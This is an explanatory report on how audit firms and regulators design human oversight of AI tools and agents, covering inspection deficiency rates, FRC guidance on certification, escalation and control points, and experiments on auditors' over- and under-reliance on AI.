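An audit is useful only if people trust it, and investors may not trust an opinion without an accountable professional behind it. The available evidence is thin. In a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, 15% of investors had little or no trust in the way auditors use AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. They worried about weaker scepticism and hallucinations (convincing but false outputs). But a person still signs the audits they were asked about, so the survey doesn't show how investors would react to an opinion that nobody signed.

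Whether people accept an audit without a human signature does not depend closely on how accurate the models are. People might still want a signature long after models outperform auditors, or they might stop caring once lenders and stock exchanges accept something else. While the preference lasts, it is a good reason to keep a professional responsible for the audit opinion, but it does not determine how much that professional should check.

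### How often human audits fall short

The case against keeping a human expert responsible starts with the record of human auditors. In the United States, the usual measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed the opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a combined Big Four rate of 8% in the 2025 inspections. Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%.

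Rates are much higher elsewhere. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate at 39% for all the firms it inspected. Audits of brokerage firms did even worse, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The FRC instead reports the share of audits that need no more than limited improvements, so the table shows the share that needed more.

| Audits inspected | Measure | Latest rate | Year before | Source |
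|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Big Four | Part I.A deficiency | 8% (2025) | 20% | Ho and Flook |
| US, BDO | Part I.A deficiency | 34% (2025) | 60% | Ho and Flook |
| US, Grant Thornton | Part I.A deficiency | 33% (2025) | 48% | Ho and Flook |
| US, all inspected firms | Part I.A deficiency | 39% (2024) | 46% | PCAOB |
| US, brokerage firms' audits | Any fault | 66% (2025) | Over 75% | Bloomberg Tax |
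| UK, six largest firms | More than limited improvements needed | 17% (2025/26) | 14% | FRC |
| UK, other firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers | More than limited improvements needed | 54% (2025/26) | 62% | FRC |

The British figure for smaller firms comes from only 13 inspections. Across all 116 inspections, the FRC judged that three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before.

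A deficiency in an audit does not show that the accounts were wrong. At Deloitte's US firm, the PCAOB found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. In one of them, the firm had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue and had not tested any controls over the prices that some units used to record revenue. The revenue may still have been correct. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's management or books. None of the three cases led to a finding that the audit opinion was incorrect.

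The American rates do not describe the average audit either, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk and only 12 at random. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based group. Inspectors also review only parts of an audit, so a clean inspection does not prove that the opinion was right. The British rates may be more representative of the largest firms, since the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits and found no significant difference in quality.

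The American improvement is also open to some doubt. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and stayed there in 2023 before falling. EY attributes its best-ever result to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the regulator has become more lenient since the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The post puts the chance of a random fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, which an AI model calculated and the author checked.

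That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it holds only if inspectors chose comparable audits in both years, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable over time. The author admits that the theory of political pressure is speculative. EY's explanation is no better supported, so the fall to 8% is not yet evidence that technology improves audits.

These rates weaken the claim that a human signature guarantees careful work, but they do not show that an audit with less human involvement would be better. Inspectors have no comparable set of audits in which AI did the work with little human involvement, and a missing test would be just as much of a deficiency if an AI agent had left it out.

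### Cost and false comfort

Checking also takes time. If a person needs three minutes to recheck each of the 400 expenses an agent vouched, a full recheck takes 20 hours and may use up most of the time the agent saved. Rechecking a random 40 takes two hours, but if the agent got eight of the 400 wrong, the sample has only a 57% chance of including any of those errors.

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member who now works for the AI-focused audit firm Oath CPAs, thinks clients should see the savings from AI in their fees. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she says Oath charges 25% less than traditional firms and wants "machine checking machine", with a human accountable for the audit opinion. She has a commercial interest in this model and offers no results on its quality. Her main concerns about it include hallucinations and automation bias.

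Grant Thornton's UK head of audit, Wendy Russell, fears that competition for faster and cheaper automated audits will become a race to the bottom. She told the Financial Times that an audit contains hundreds or even thousands of judgements. Her firm also has an interest in how this competition develops, because it competes with four much larger firms that can spend more on AI. But neither of the two women wants to remove the accountable auditor, so they disagree less than they seem to.

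A reviewer who checks very little may be worse than none. If the team building a tool expects the audit partner to catch the tool's mistakes, it may test less thoroughly, while the partner assumes the tests were thorough and skims the output. Everyone then relies on a review that the audit file records but nobody properly carried out. Late and ineffective review was a problem even before AI agents. The FRC lists senior reviewers joining too late among the common causes of poor audits.

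### Regulators' doubts

In May 2026, financial regulators warned that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They said financial institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as those institutions would have done before the technology arrived. The speakers included executives from the Bank of England and, depending on the version of the article, from either the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, or Iosco, the international body of securities regulators.

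Firms had already raised the problem at the roundtables described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Participants said that agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop, and that traditional checks based on understanding a model's inner workings were no longer tenable for complex AI. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary.

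Other regulators still want people to oversee AI. By late May the European Banking Authority had been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee AI, even in repetitive back-office work, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). In October the UK's Financial Conduct Authority called for human oversight proportionate to risk and for senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

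These positions are compatible if accountability and checking are treated as separate questions. The regulators all want an accountable person, but they differ over how much of the machine's work that person, or anyone else, should inspect. Breeden was also talking about agents that trade and make payments, which can do damage within seconds. An auditor has weeks before the opinion is due, so speed is a weaker objection to human checking in an audit. Volume is a stronger objection, because nobody can reread an agent's treatment of two million sales.

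Audit regulators have so far been less doubtful about the human role. Moriarty told City AM that the FRC's job is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, said in September 2026 that AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). His view is as much a forecast as a principle, because AI can do a growing part of the job.

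### Lawyers

Courts have repeatedly had to decide what lawyers are responsible for when they sign work done by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One had done the research, and the other signed without checking the cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

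The High Court in London took the same position in *Ayinde* (2025), which it heard together with a second case. In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. Invented citations have kept appearing since, so sanctions have not stopped the practice, though it might be more common without them. Courts also have an advantage over audit regulators, because an opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation, while an audit has no opponent who will search the file for mistakes.

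The American Bar Association, whose ethics opinions are influential but not binding, advises in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that how much lawyers need to check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants to summarise a large set of contracts might first test the tool on a smaller set, comparing each summary with the contract. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every remaining contract. Lawyers still may not leave matters of professional judgement to the tool alone. Testing a tool on a sample is close to what an audit firm does when it certifies one, and it has the same weakness, because success on one set of contracts is weak evidence that the tool will handle an unusual clause in another.

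In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, where claims are normally worth up to £10,000. The system drafts letters and court documents, but the client must approve each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. One of its founders, the solicitor Philip Young, planned to check every output at first and later check only a sample.

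The regulator could accept this smaller role partly because the work is narrow and repetitive. Garfield also cannot propose case law, the kind of output that misled the lawyers in *Mata*. An audit firm could set similar limits, for example by letting an agent match invoices but not decide whether a mismatch matters.

### Doctors

Utah reduced the human role further in January 2026, when it announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system asks the patient about symptoms and other medicines, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. At launch the trial covered about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excluded controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class alone.

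The state accepted AI prescription renewals for several reasons. A clinician had already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the system's decision was much easier than the original prescriber's. The system could hand off doubtful cases, and the company's malpractice insurance covered the AI. The state also wanted to reduce delays, because patients waiting for a routine renewal may stop taking their medicine. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong, and urgent care is different from renewing a prescription.

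The threshold of 250 renewals gives useful but limited assurance. If doctors found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence (using the common approximation 3 ÷ 250). That may be tolerable for low-risk medicines when a pharmacist also sees each prescription.

An audit firm could run a similar trial for vouching, with a separate threshold for each type of expense, because a careful person can establish whether an invoice matches the ledger. A trial for fraud would be much harder. A run of 250 audits might contain only a handful of frauds, and if the agent and the auditors both missed one, that audit would count as a success.

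## How is human oversight designed into an audit?

Before any team uses an AI tool, the audit firm's technical staff decide which steps the tool carries out, what it must show a person, and how much of its output the team must verify. The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI for these staff. The two worked examples in the guidance describe a hypothetical firm, so they show what the regulator considers a reasonable design but not how well that design performs on real audits.

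### What can go wrong

The FRC is concerned with three risks to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient, people may misuse sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow an approach that breaches auditing standards even if the tool works and everyone follows instructions.

A language model's output may contain invented information, omissions, distorted meanings, faulty reasoning or contradictions. The user's instructions can also make the output deficient. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses the controls share. If five controls depend on the same administrator's password, each could pass individually, making the overall verdict far too favourable.

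Systems with several components can fail in further ways. A small error in one step can grow in the next, and information can lose its meaning as it passes between components. An agentic system may also shorten its original instructions to save space as it works. For example, an instruction to test expenses over £10,000, "including those split across several invoices", might become "test expenses over £10,000". The agent would then miss the split expenses, even if it followed the shortened instruction correctly.

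Misuse is harder to catch by checking the output, because the output contains no error. For example, an auditor might treat a tool's risk assessment as the conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's judgement.

A faulty methodology is even harder to catch on a single audit. Suppose a firm's manual says that a low anomaly score is enough evidence that a sale took place. Even if every team followed the manual correctly, their audits would all have the same gap in evidence. The FRC doesn't require an AI procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, as long as the methodology doesn't overstate what the procedure proves and the audit as a whole meets the standards. It recommends involving methodology specialists throughout a tool's development, since a reviewer who relies on the manual is unlikely to notice an error in it.

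### Trading one safeguard for another

The guidance groups the defences against deficient output into four categories: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Designers can split a job into smaller steps, make the model cite a source for each statement, pass arithmetic to a calculator, and limit what the tool may do without permission. Certification then establishes whether the tool works for a particular use, so a tool that passes for board minutes would need further work before anyone used it on leases. Testing is very important because firms can rarely examine a model's training data or internal logic. Staff training covers when to use the tool and how it tends to fail, and a firm's policies may restrict staff to prompts that specialists have written and tested. Finally, people check the work during the audit itself.

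How extensive a review needs to be can depend on the other safeguards in place. The FRC accepts that a less extensive review may be enough if a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. A more extensive review may be appropriate if auditors write their own prompts, because central tests are then a weaker guide to how the tool will behave on their audit.

If a tool makes a serious mistake in 10% of documents and reviewers miss 20% of those mistakes, 2% of documents will have a serious mistake that nobody caught. If better design cuts the tool's error rate to 4%, the firm could switch to a quicker review that misses half of the mistakes and still have uncaught mistakes in only 2% of documents.

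This calculation probably overstates how well the quicker review works. The redesign may have removed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, leaving those that look plausible. If the quicker review misses 80% of these, mistakes get through in 3.2% of documents, which is more than before. A firm therefore needs to test the review and the tool together before deciding that the exchange is safe. The FRC offers no formula and leaves the balance to professional judgement.

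Extra review can't make up for every weakness in a tool. The FRC says a firm has reason to control more tightly when and how staff use a tool if the tool has deficiencies that reviewers may not reliably identify.

### Board minutes

In the FRC's first example, a language model summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors assess risk. Software first divides the minutes into labelled segments so the model can cite the source of each point. The model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results.

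The search across meetings can reveal patterns that no single meeting would. The board might discuss a late-paying customer in March, a larger overdraft in June and a postponed factory in September. Each item could be routine, but together they may suggest that the company is running short of cash. The prompts also instruct the model to include matters whose relevance is unclear.

The auditor still has to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must study the cited passages closely. The tool therefore saves little reading, but it helps the auditor focus on the most relevant parts and may pick up something they would have missed.

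The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system could remove the need to read the minutes in full. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that having a person read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence in the output. Because a person reads the minutes, the firm can certify a tool that sometimes leaves things out. It would have tolerated fewer deficiencies if auditors were going to rely on the summary alone.

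An auditor who starts with the summary may read the minutes looking only for the points it mentions, so reading the source doesn't guarantee an independent check. The FRC wants staff to learn about automation bias, but its example doesn't require them to read the minutes first. For a different task, reviewing an AI-drafted list of risks, the FRC suggests that auditors might identify the risks themselves and compare the two lists. That takes longer but can reveal omissions that a reader of the AI's list would have no reason to notice.

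### Contract selection

In the second example, people have a much smaller role in checking. Auditors often test a sample of contracts to see whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly. In the FRC's example, an AI tool chooses the sample by looking for contracts where a misstatement is more likely.

A language model first extracts relevant terms from every contract. Some terms, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract period, indicate risk by their presence alone. Others need interpretation. For example, a software company might sell a licence together with three years of support. If these are distinct promises, the company may have to record the licence revenue immediately and spread the support revenue over three years. The model evaluates such terms against written criteria, and a separate component calculates a risk score for each contract. Auditors then test every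 contract that scores above a threshold.

The auditor judges whether the tool's output as a whole fits what is known about the company, and nobody has to check whether each contract was classified correctly. If the tool found hardly any refund terms at a wholesaler known for generous returns, the auditor should suspect a fault. The tool also refers a question to a person when the model's output flags uncertainty about how to apply the criteria.

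This lighter check is easier to defend because the tool only chooses which contracts to test. People still examine them, and other audit procedures may also provide evidence about revenue. The number of documents also matters, because a team can read a year's board minutes, but reading 2,000 contracts at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours.

Confidence in the classifications therefore has to come mostly from the tool's design and certification. The FRC calls the tool's performance at extracting and evaluating terms in testing "a good proxy" for its performance in use, since no one reviews the contracts individually and changes the results. But test performance is a good proxy only if the test contracts resemble the client's. The hypothetical firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, and sets criteria for when a team may use it.

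### Choosing the threshold

The score threshold determines how many contracts people test and how many risky ones they miss. Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, of which 100 are higher risk. The firm compares two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk contracts selected | 90 | 97 |
| Other contracts selected | 95 | 285 |
| Total to test | 185 | 382 |
| Higher-risk contracts missed | 10 | 3 |

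With the lower threshold, auditors test 197 more contracts to include seven more higher-risk ones, or about 28 extra tests for each. If each test takes two hours, the 197 tests add 394 hours of work.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the contracts. Suppose the materiality threshold is £2 million. If the ten missed contracts are worth £100,000 each, they could overstate revenue by at most £1 million, although errors elsewhere might push the total over the threshold. If they are worth £500,000 each, four entirely fictitious contracts would reach the threshold. The decision also depends on how much evidence the team will get from other tests of revenue.

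The firm can fill in this table only during certification, when specialists have already classified the test contracts. On a live audit, the team sees the 185 selected contracts but doesn't know that ten risky ones remain among the other 1,815. If it checked 60 of the 1,815 at random, it would have only a 29% chance of including any of the ten. The same sample would be much better at exposing a breakdown in the tool. If 60 of the 1,815 were higher risk, the chance of finding at least one would be about 87%.

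India's audit regulator recommends periodically testing items that a tool has classed as low risk. The FRC's example uses a less direct check, in which auditors testing the selected contracts should watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected.

Changing the threshold also does little to compensate for terms the model failed to extract. Suppose a refund clause adds three points to a contract's score and a term of more than five years adds one. A seven-year contract with a refund clause scores four, so the firm could include it by lowering the threshold from four to three. But if the model misses the clause, the contract scores only one. To catch it, the firm would have to select every contract longer than five years.

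### When the model is wrong but confident

Escalation is supposed to bring difficult cases to a person, but it depends on the model identifying them as difficult. The FRC warns that a tool may "sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong". A model that misses a refund clause and reports no uncertainty won't escalate the contract.

Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of the 2,000 contracts. It escalates 160 contracts, including 40 of the 60 it got wrong, and the auditors resolve all of them correctly. The other 20 errors remain among the 1,840 contracts that nobody has checked. Oversight would look effective because the audit file would show 160 reasonable escalations, all resolved correctly, and no sign of the remaining errors.

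A more confident model might also make 60 errors but escalate only 30 contracts, ten of which it had misclassified. The other 50 errors would remain, and the audit team might prefer this model because it interrupted them less. A low escalation rate can therefore mean that a model is accurate or that it is overconfident.

During certification, the hypothetical firm gives the model ambiguous contracts to see whether it escalates them. This test is useful, but it covers only cases that people already recognise as ambiguous. The firm should also include contracts that look simple but aren't, such as one whose main text rules out refunds while a schedule 40 pages later allows them.

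The most important result is the error rate among contracts that the model doesn't escalate, because nobody will check those individually. The FRC's wider advice on certification includes tests for overconfidence but doesn't explicitly include this measure. If the model left 450 of 500 test contracts unescalated and got nine of those 450 wrong, the rate would be 2%. A firm could then decide whether that was acceptable for the planned use.

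Some checks work regardless of how confident the model is. A rule could send a contract to a person if the contract contains the word "refund" but the model extracted no refund clause. That would catch some confident errors, but it would miss a refund clause worded as a promise to "return all sums paid". Random checks can find errors of any kind, but the sample has to be large if the errors are rare.

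### One model checking another

A second model can also review the first model's work. The FRC suggests that different models may have different strengths and biases, so one may detect what another misses. The FRC also thinks a model can usefully review its own earlier output if it is given different instructions.

The benefit of having a second model check the first depends on how many weaknesses they share. Suppose the first model makes 60 errors and the second normally catches 90% of errors. At that rate, six would remain. But suppose 40 of the errors arise because neither model recognises "return all sums paid" as a refund term. If the second model catches none of these and 90% of the other 20, it leaves 42 errors.

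The FRC recommends asking the same model several times to reduce the effect of random variation between answers, but this has a similar limit. If a model misreads a clause in one run out of five, a majority vote will correct the mistake, but it can't correct a misreading that occurs in every run, because all the answers will agree.

Buying the second model from another vendor may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors, since both vendors may have trained their models on much of the same public text. A firm can measure how often their errors overlap during certification by giving both models the same contracts with known answers. If each model gets 60 of 2,000 wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about two contracts. If they are both wrong on 40, their agreement is a poor reason to reduce human review.

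Disagreement between models can help decide what a person should review. If one model finds a refund clause and the other doesn't, the system can escalate the contract even if both have high confidence scores. This catches some errors that escalation based on low confidence would miss, but it doesn't catch errors that both models make.

### Where to put control points

A firm can also set control points, at which a person must look at an agent's work. According to the FRC, these might come when an intermediate result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. The choice of control points should reflect where the output is most likely to be deficient, whether a person could do anything about it, and how much an unnoticed fault would harm the audit.

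In the earlier example of an agent vouching 400 expenses, the first control point could come right after the agent selects the expenses. A check there also keeps the team from having to repeat the whole job if the selection is poor.

The agent should stop again before it emails the client about a missing invoice. Nobody can take the message back, and it may alert a dishonest manager to the expenses the auditors are questioning. A person should also review the mismatches before the agent drafts a conclusion, because the agent may have explained away a difference that needs investigation.

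Approving every comparison would add far less, because someone who has approved 390 correct comparisons may hardly look at the next one. It is better to focus on steps where a person is likely to change the result. Certification can help identify these steps. If an agent extracts invoice details correctly 99% of the time but explains mismatches correctly only 85% of the time, the explanations deserve more of the reviewer's time.

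### Who should make the decisions

A person at a control point can make the output worse. The FRC warns of decisions by auditors who don't understand the task, lack the relevant technical knowledge or accept the tool's suggestions too readily. A firm therefore has to choose the right person for each decision as well as the right moment.

A trainee can usually confirm that an invoice has the right date, but deciding whether a software licence and its support are distinct promises requires someone who knows the revenue accounting rules. Some judgements may need an outside specialist. The hypothetical firm suggests having board minutes reviewed by someone who understands the company, because general accounting knowledge may not be enough to recognise a surprising omission.

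In its 2026 review of audit quality, the FRC reports that some firms are also placing more emphasis on curiosity and the ability to question and explore uncertainty when they recruit. The firms see these qualities as increasingly important where staff might rely too much on automated output. This is a reasonable response, but the FRC offers no evidence that the new recruits catch more errors.

Senior staff also have to be available when a decision is needed, since late involvement is already a common cause of poor audits. If an agent needs a senior decision in the second week of an audit and the partner doesn't look at the file until the sixth, the work will either stop or continue with approval from someone less qualified.

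### Certification at the six largest firms

The best public evidence on how British firms certify their tools is the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The regulator requested information from the firms in April 2024, met them that summer, and examined their policies and a small sample of tools.

All six firms had a process for certifying tools before deployment, and all tested whether tools worked as intended and produced reliable output. But some processes were less mature and lacked a formal written policy. Some firms had never formally certified certain older tools, although they said they had tested these tools when they introduced them.

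Only two firms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates. Others said they explained these in training and guidance instead. That may be enough if staff read the material, but it is harder to confirm that the people who approved the tool considered when it shouldn't be used. Most firms applied the same certification process regardless of the tool's assessed risk. This is simple and consistent, but an agent that drafts conclusions probably needs more testing than software that adds up a ledger.

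The FRC found that firms usually recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice. Two firms asked these people to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. Language models make changes harder to notice because an outside vendor may update them. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC advises firms to monitor such updates and control whether they reach the tools auditors use.

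The largest gap was in monitoring after deployment. Firms typically counted users to manage software licences, and the FRC found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact". Accountancy Age's account suggested that one firm was an exception, but its targets were for how much staff used certain tools, not for audit quality.

This gap weakens the case for replacing human review with certification. A firm may reduce review because a tool did well in tests, but it needs results from live audits to know whether reducing review was a mistake. It could get them by running the old and new procedures side by side on some audits and recording what each missed. The FRC says that when a firm releases a tool to a limited number of teams before full certification, those teams often perform the alternative procedures in full. Continuing this on a small share of audits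 after certification would be expensive, but it would show whether the tool still performed as well as in testing.

The 2025 findings are a poor guide to how firms certify today's agents, because the firms then used generative AI only for assistance, such as chatbots, and not for the audit procedures that the review covered. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not address the additional risks of AI and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make those changes as soon as possible, because auditors were already using tools based on other forms of AI.

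In July 2026, the FRC announced a follow-up on generative AI that will examine how the largest firms govern, control and monitor its use in audits. Inspectors had seen little use of generative AI over the previous year, although AI-enabled scoring of transactions and automated matching of evidence were increasingly common. In September, the 2025 certification review was still the latest listed on the FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews* page.

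## Do expert reviewers catch the model's errors?

Certification can't remove every error from a tool, so firms count on auditors to catch some of the rest. Reviewers can rely on a tool too much, by accepting output that is wrong, or too little, by rejecting or discounting output that is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, summarises earlier research that distinguishes two kinds of error caused by relying too much. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by accepting an agent's mistaken explanation of a mismatch. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag, such as a doubtful expense that the agent never selected.

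Researchers can measure these failures in an experiment because they know in advance which outputs are wrong. Few such experiments have involved practising auditors, and none of those described here measured both the share of a language model's errors that auditors catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies of older AI systems or of people outside accounting.

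### Auditors who discount good evidence

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors give the same evidence less weight when it comes from an AI system. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 senior associates at Big Four firms with an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor of a fictional bank and judged its allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that customers may not repay.

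The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some participants read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others read that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and the researchers described both sources as approved by the firm and equally reliable.

The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its own figure. In one version, the bank's managers let loan officers judge property values using a variety of methods. In the other, the managers applied market data uniformly, which looked more rigorous but left just as much room for bias. The table shows the average adjustment that auditors proposed.

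| Bank's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| More structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank's method looked rigorous, auditors who had heard from the AI system proposed 43% less than those who had heard from human specialists. When the method was looser, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Auditors didn't fully rely on the human specialists either, since no group's average came close to $28 million.

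The auditors' ratings of the bank's evidence help explain the pattern. Auditors rated this evidence more highly when the method was structured, whichever source had supplied the contrary evidence. But higher ratings clearly led to smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI system. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) suggest that auditors use the type of source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence itself.

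The result is less robust than it looks in the table. The researchers left out 29 people who had wrongly answered check questions about the case. With everyone included, the combined effect of source and structure was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16, one-tailed). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so some may have been reacting to something unfamiliar.

People familiar with AI seem more willing to accept its estimates. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, 115 financial executives valued a fictional company's patent after seeing an estimate from its auditor. Executives whose companies used AI moved closer to the estimate when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human. But the participants were acting for the audited company and had no duty to be sceptical of the auditor's figure.

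Familiarity with auditing doesn't have the same effect. Gies College of Business (2026) reports on two newer experiments in which auditors defensively discounted high-quality advice that specialists had prepared with AI, because it made them doubt their own AI skills. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers say the defensive reaction came from experienced auditors who lacked the digital skills their firms had started to demand, and not from the opacity of the algorithms, as they had expected. If difficult questions go to the most senior person available, they may therefore reach someone inclined to dismiss the tool.

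According to Gies College of Business (2025), Commerford and Ulla found that how much people rely on an algorithm's estimates depends partly on how the firm describes the algorithm's ability to adapt.

### Reviewers who accept wrong output

Evidence that people rely too much on AI comes mostly from simpler tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 participants tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, along with values that an AI system had extracted from them. Participants had to accept each value or flag it as wrong. They weren't professional auditors, but the task closely resembles checking an agent's extraction of invoice amounts.

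The researchers varied whether, for each participant, the AI system was right or wrong on all of the first three tables. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to enter the correct value. This small amount of extra work made people accept more mistakes. Participants' attitude to AI before they started was the strongest predictor of whether they caught errors, stronger than how well the AI system performed.

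In audit work, reporting an error often takes more effort than accepting the output. An auditor who agrees with an agent's comparison may only have to click a button, while one who disagrees has to find the invoice, correct the working paper and perhaps call the client. If a few keystrokes were enough to discourage the participants, this extra work could discourage auditors too, although auditors also have a licence to protect.

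Some reviewers may also catch fewer errors when an AI system is described as an employee. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents containing planted errors. Each manager read that the document came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The label made little difference for most managers. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, calling the system an employee rather than a tool reduced error detection by about 16%. It also led these managers to ask for additional review 44% more often and to place more of the responsibility on the AI system.

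This finding depends on a fairly small group. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the experiment's public registration, lists a planned sample of about 260 participants per label, and 23% of that is about 60 people. The finding still matters to audit firms that think of their agents as extra team members, because the partner of a well-staffed team can easily assume that somebody else has checked the work.

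Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee for a government report after one of its AI models introduced inaccuracies, including incorrect references, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. The report was advisory work, not an audit, and one case can't show how often this happens. But the incorrect references were still in the report when it came out, even though they are among the easiest errors to catch, since a reviewer only has to look them up.

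Reviewers may miss the model's errors because they look for the wrong things. *AI content review is crucial*, an article in the accountancy body ACCA's members' magazine, AB, argues that firms designed their reviews to catch human errors, such as misjudgements and faulty calculations. That is plausible, because managers reviewing trainees' work have seldom had to check whether a cited accounting standard exists.

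These findings are compatible with the experiments in which auditors discounted AI evidence. Auditors in the bank case could agree with the client and avoid an argument about $28 million by discounting the AI system's evidence, while reviewers doing routine checks can finish the test by accepting the AI system's output. In both cases, auditors may be making the easier choice, which leaves the client's figures unchanged. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but if it is right, auditors could miss misstatements by relying on AI either too little or too much.

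### When people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two groups in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI system (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The comparison with people alone matters to a firm deciding whether to give its auditors an AI tool, but a firm that already has the tool needs a comparison with AI alone to know whether human review improves its output.

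The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI system's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
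| Classifying bird photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |

Their explanation is that people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI system's answer. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI system.

This is a problem for audit firms because a tool is most attractive for tasks where it outperforms staff, and those are the tasks where a reviewer is least likely to improve its output. This pattern suggests leaving people to judge whether management's explanation makes sense, which they may still do better than the tool, and relying on them less for routine matching.

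The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed an average loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a match. They showed an average gain when people produced something open-ended, such as text (g = 0.19), but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

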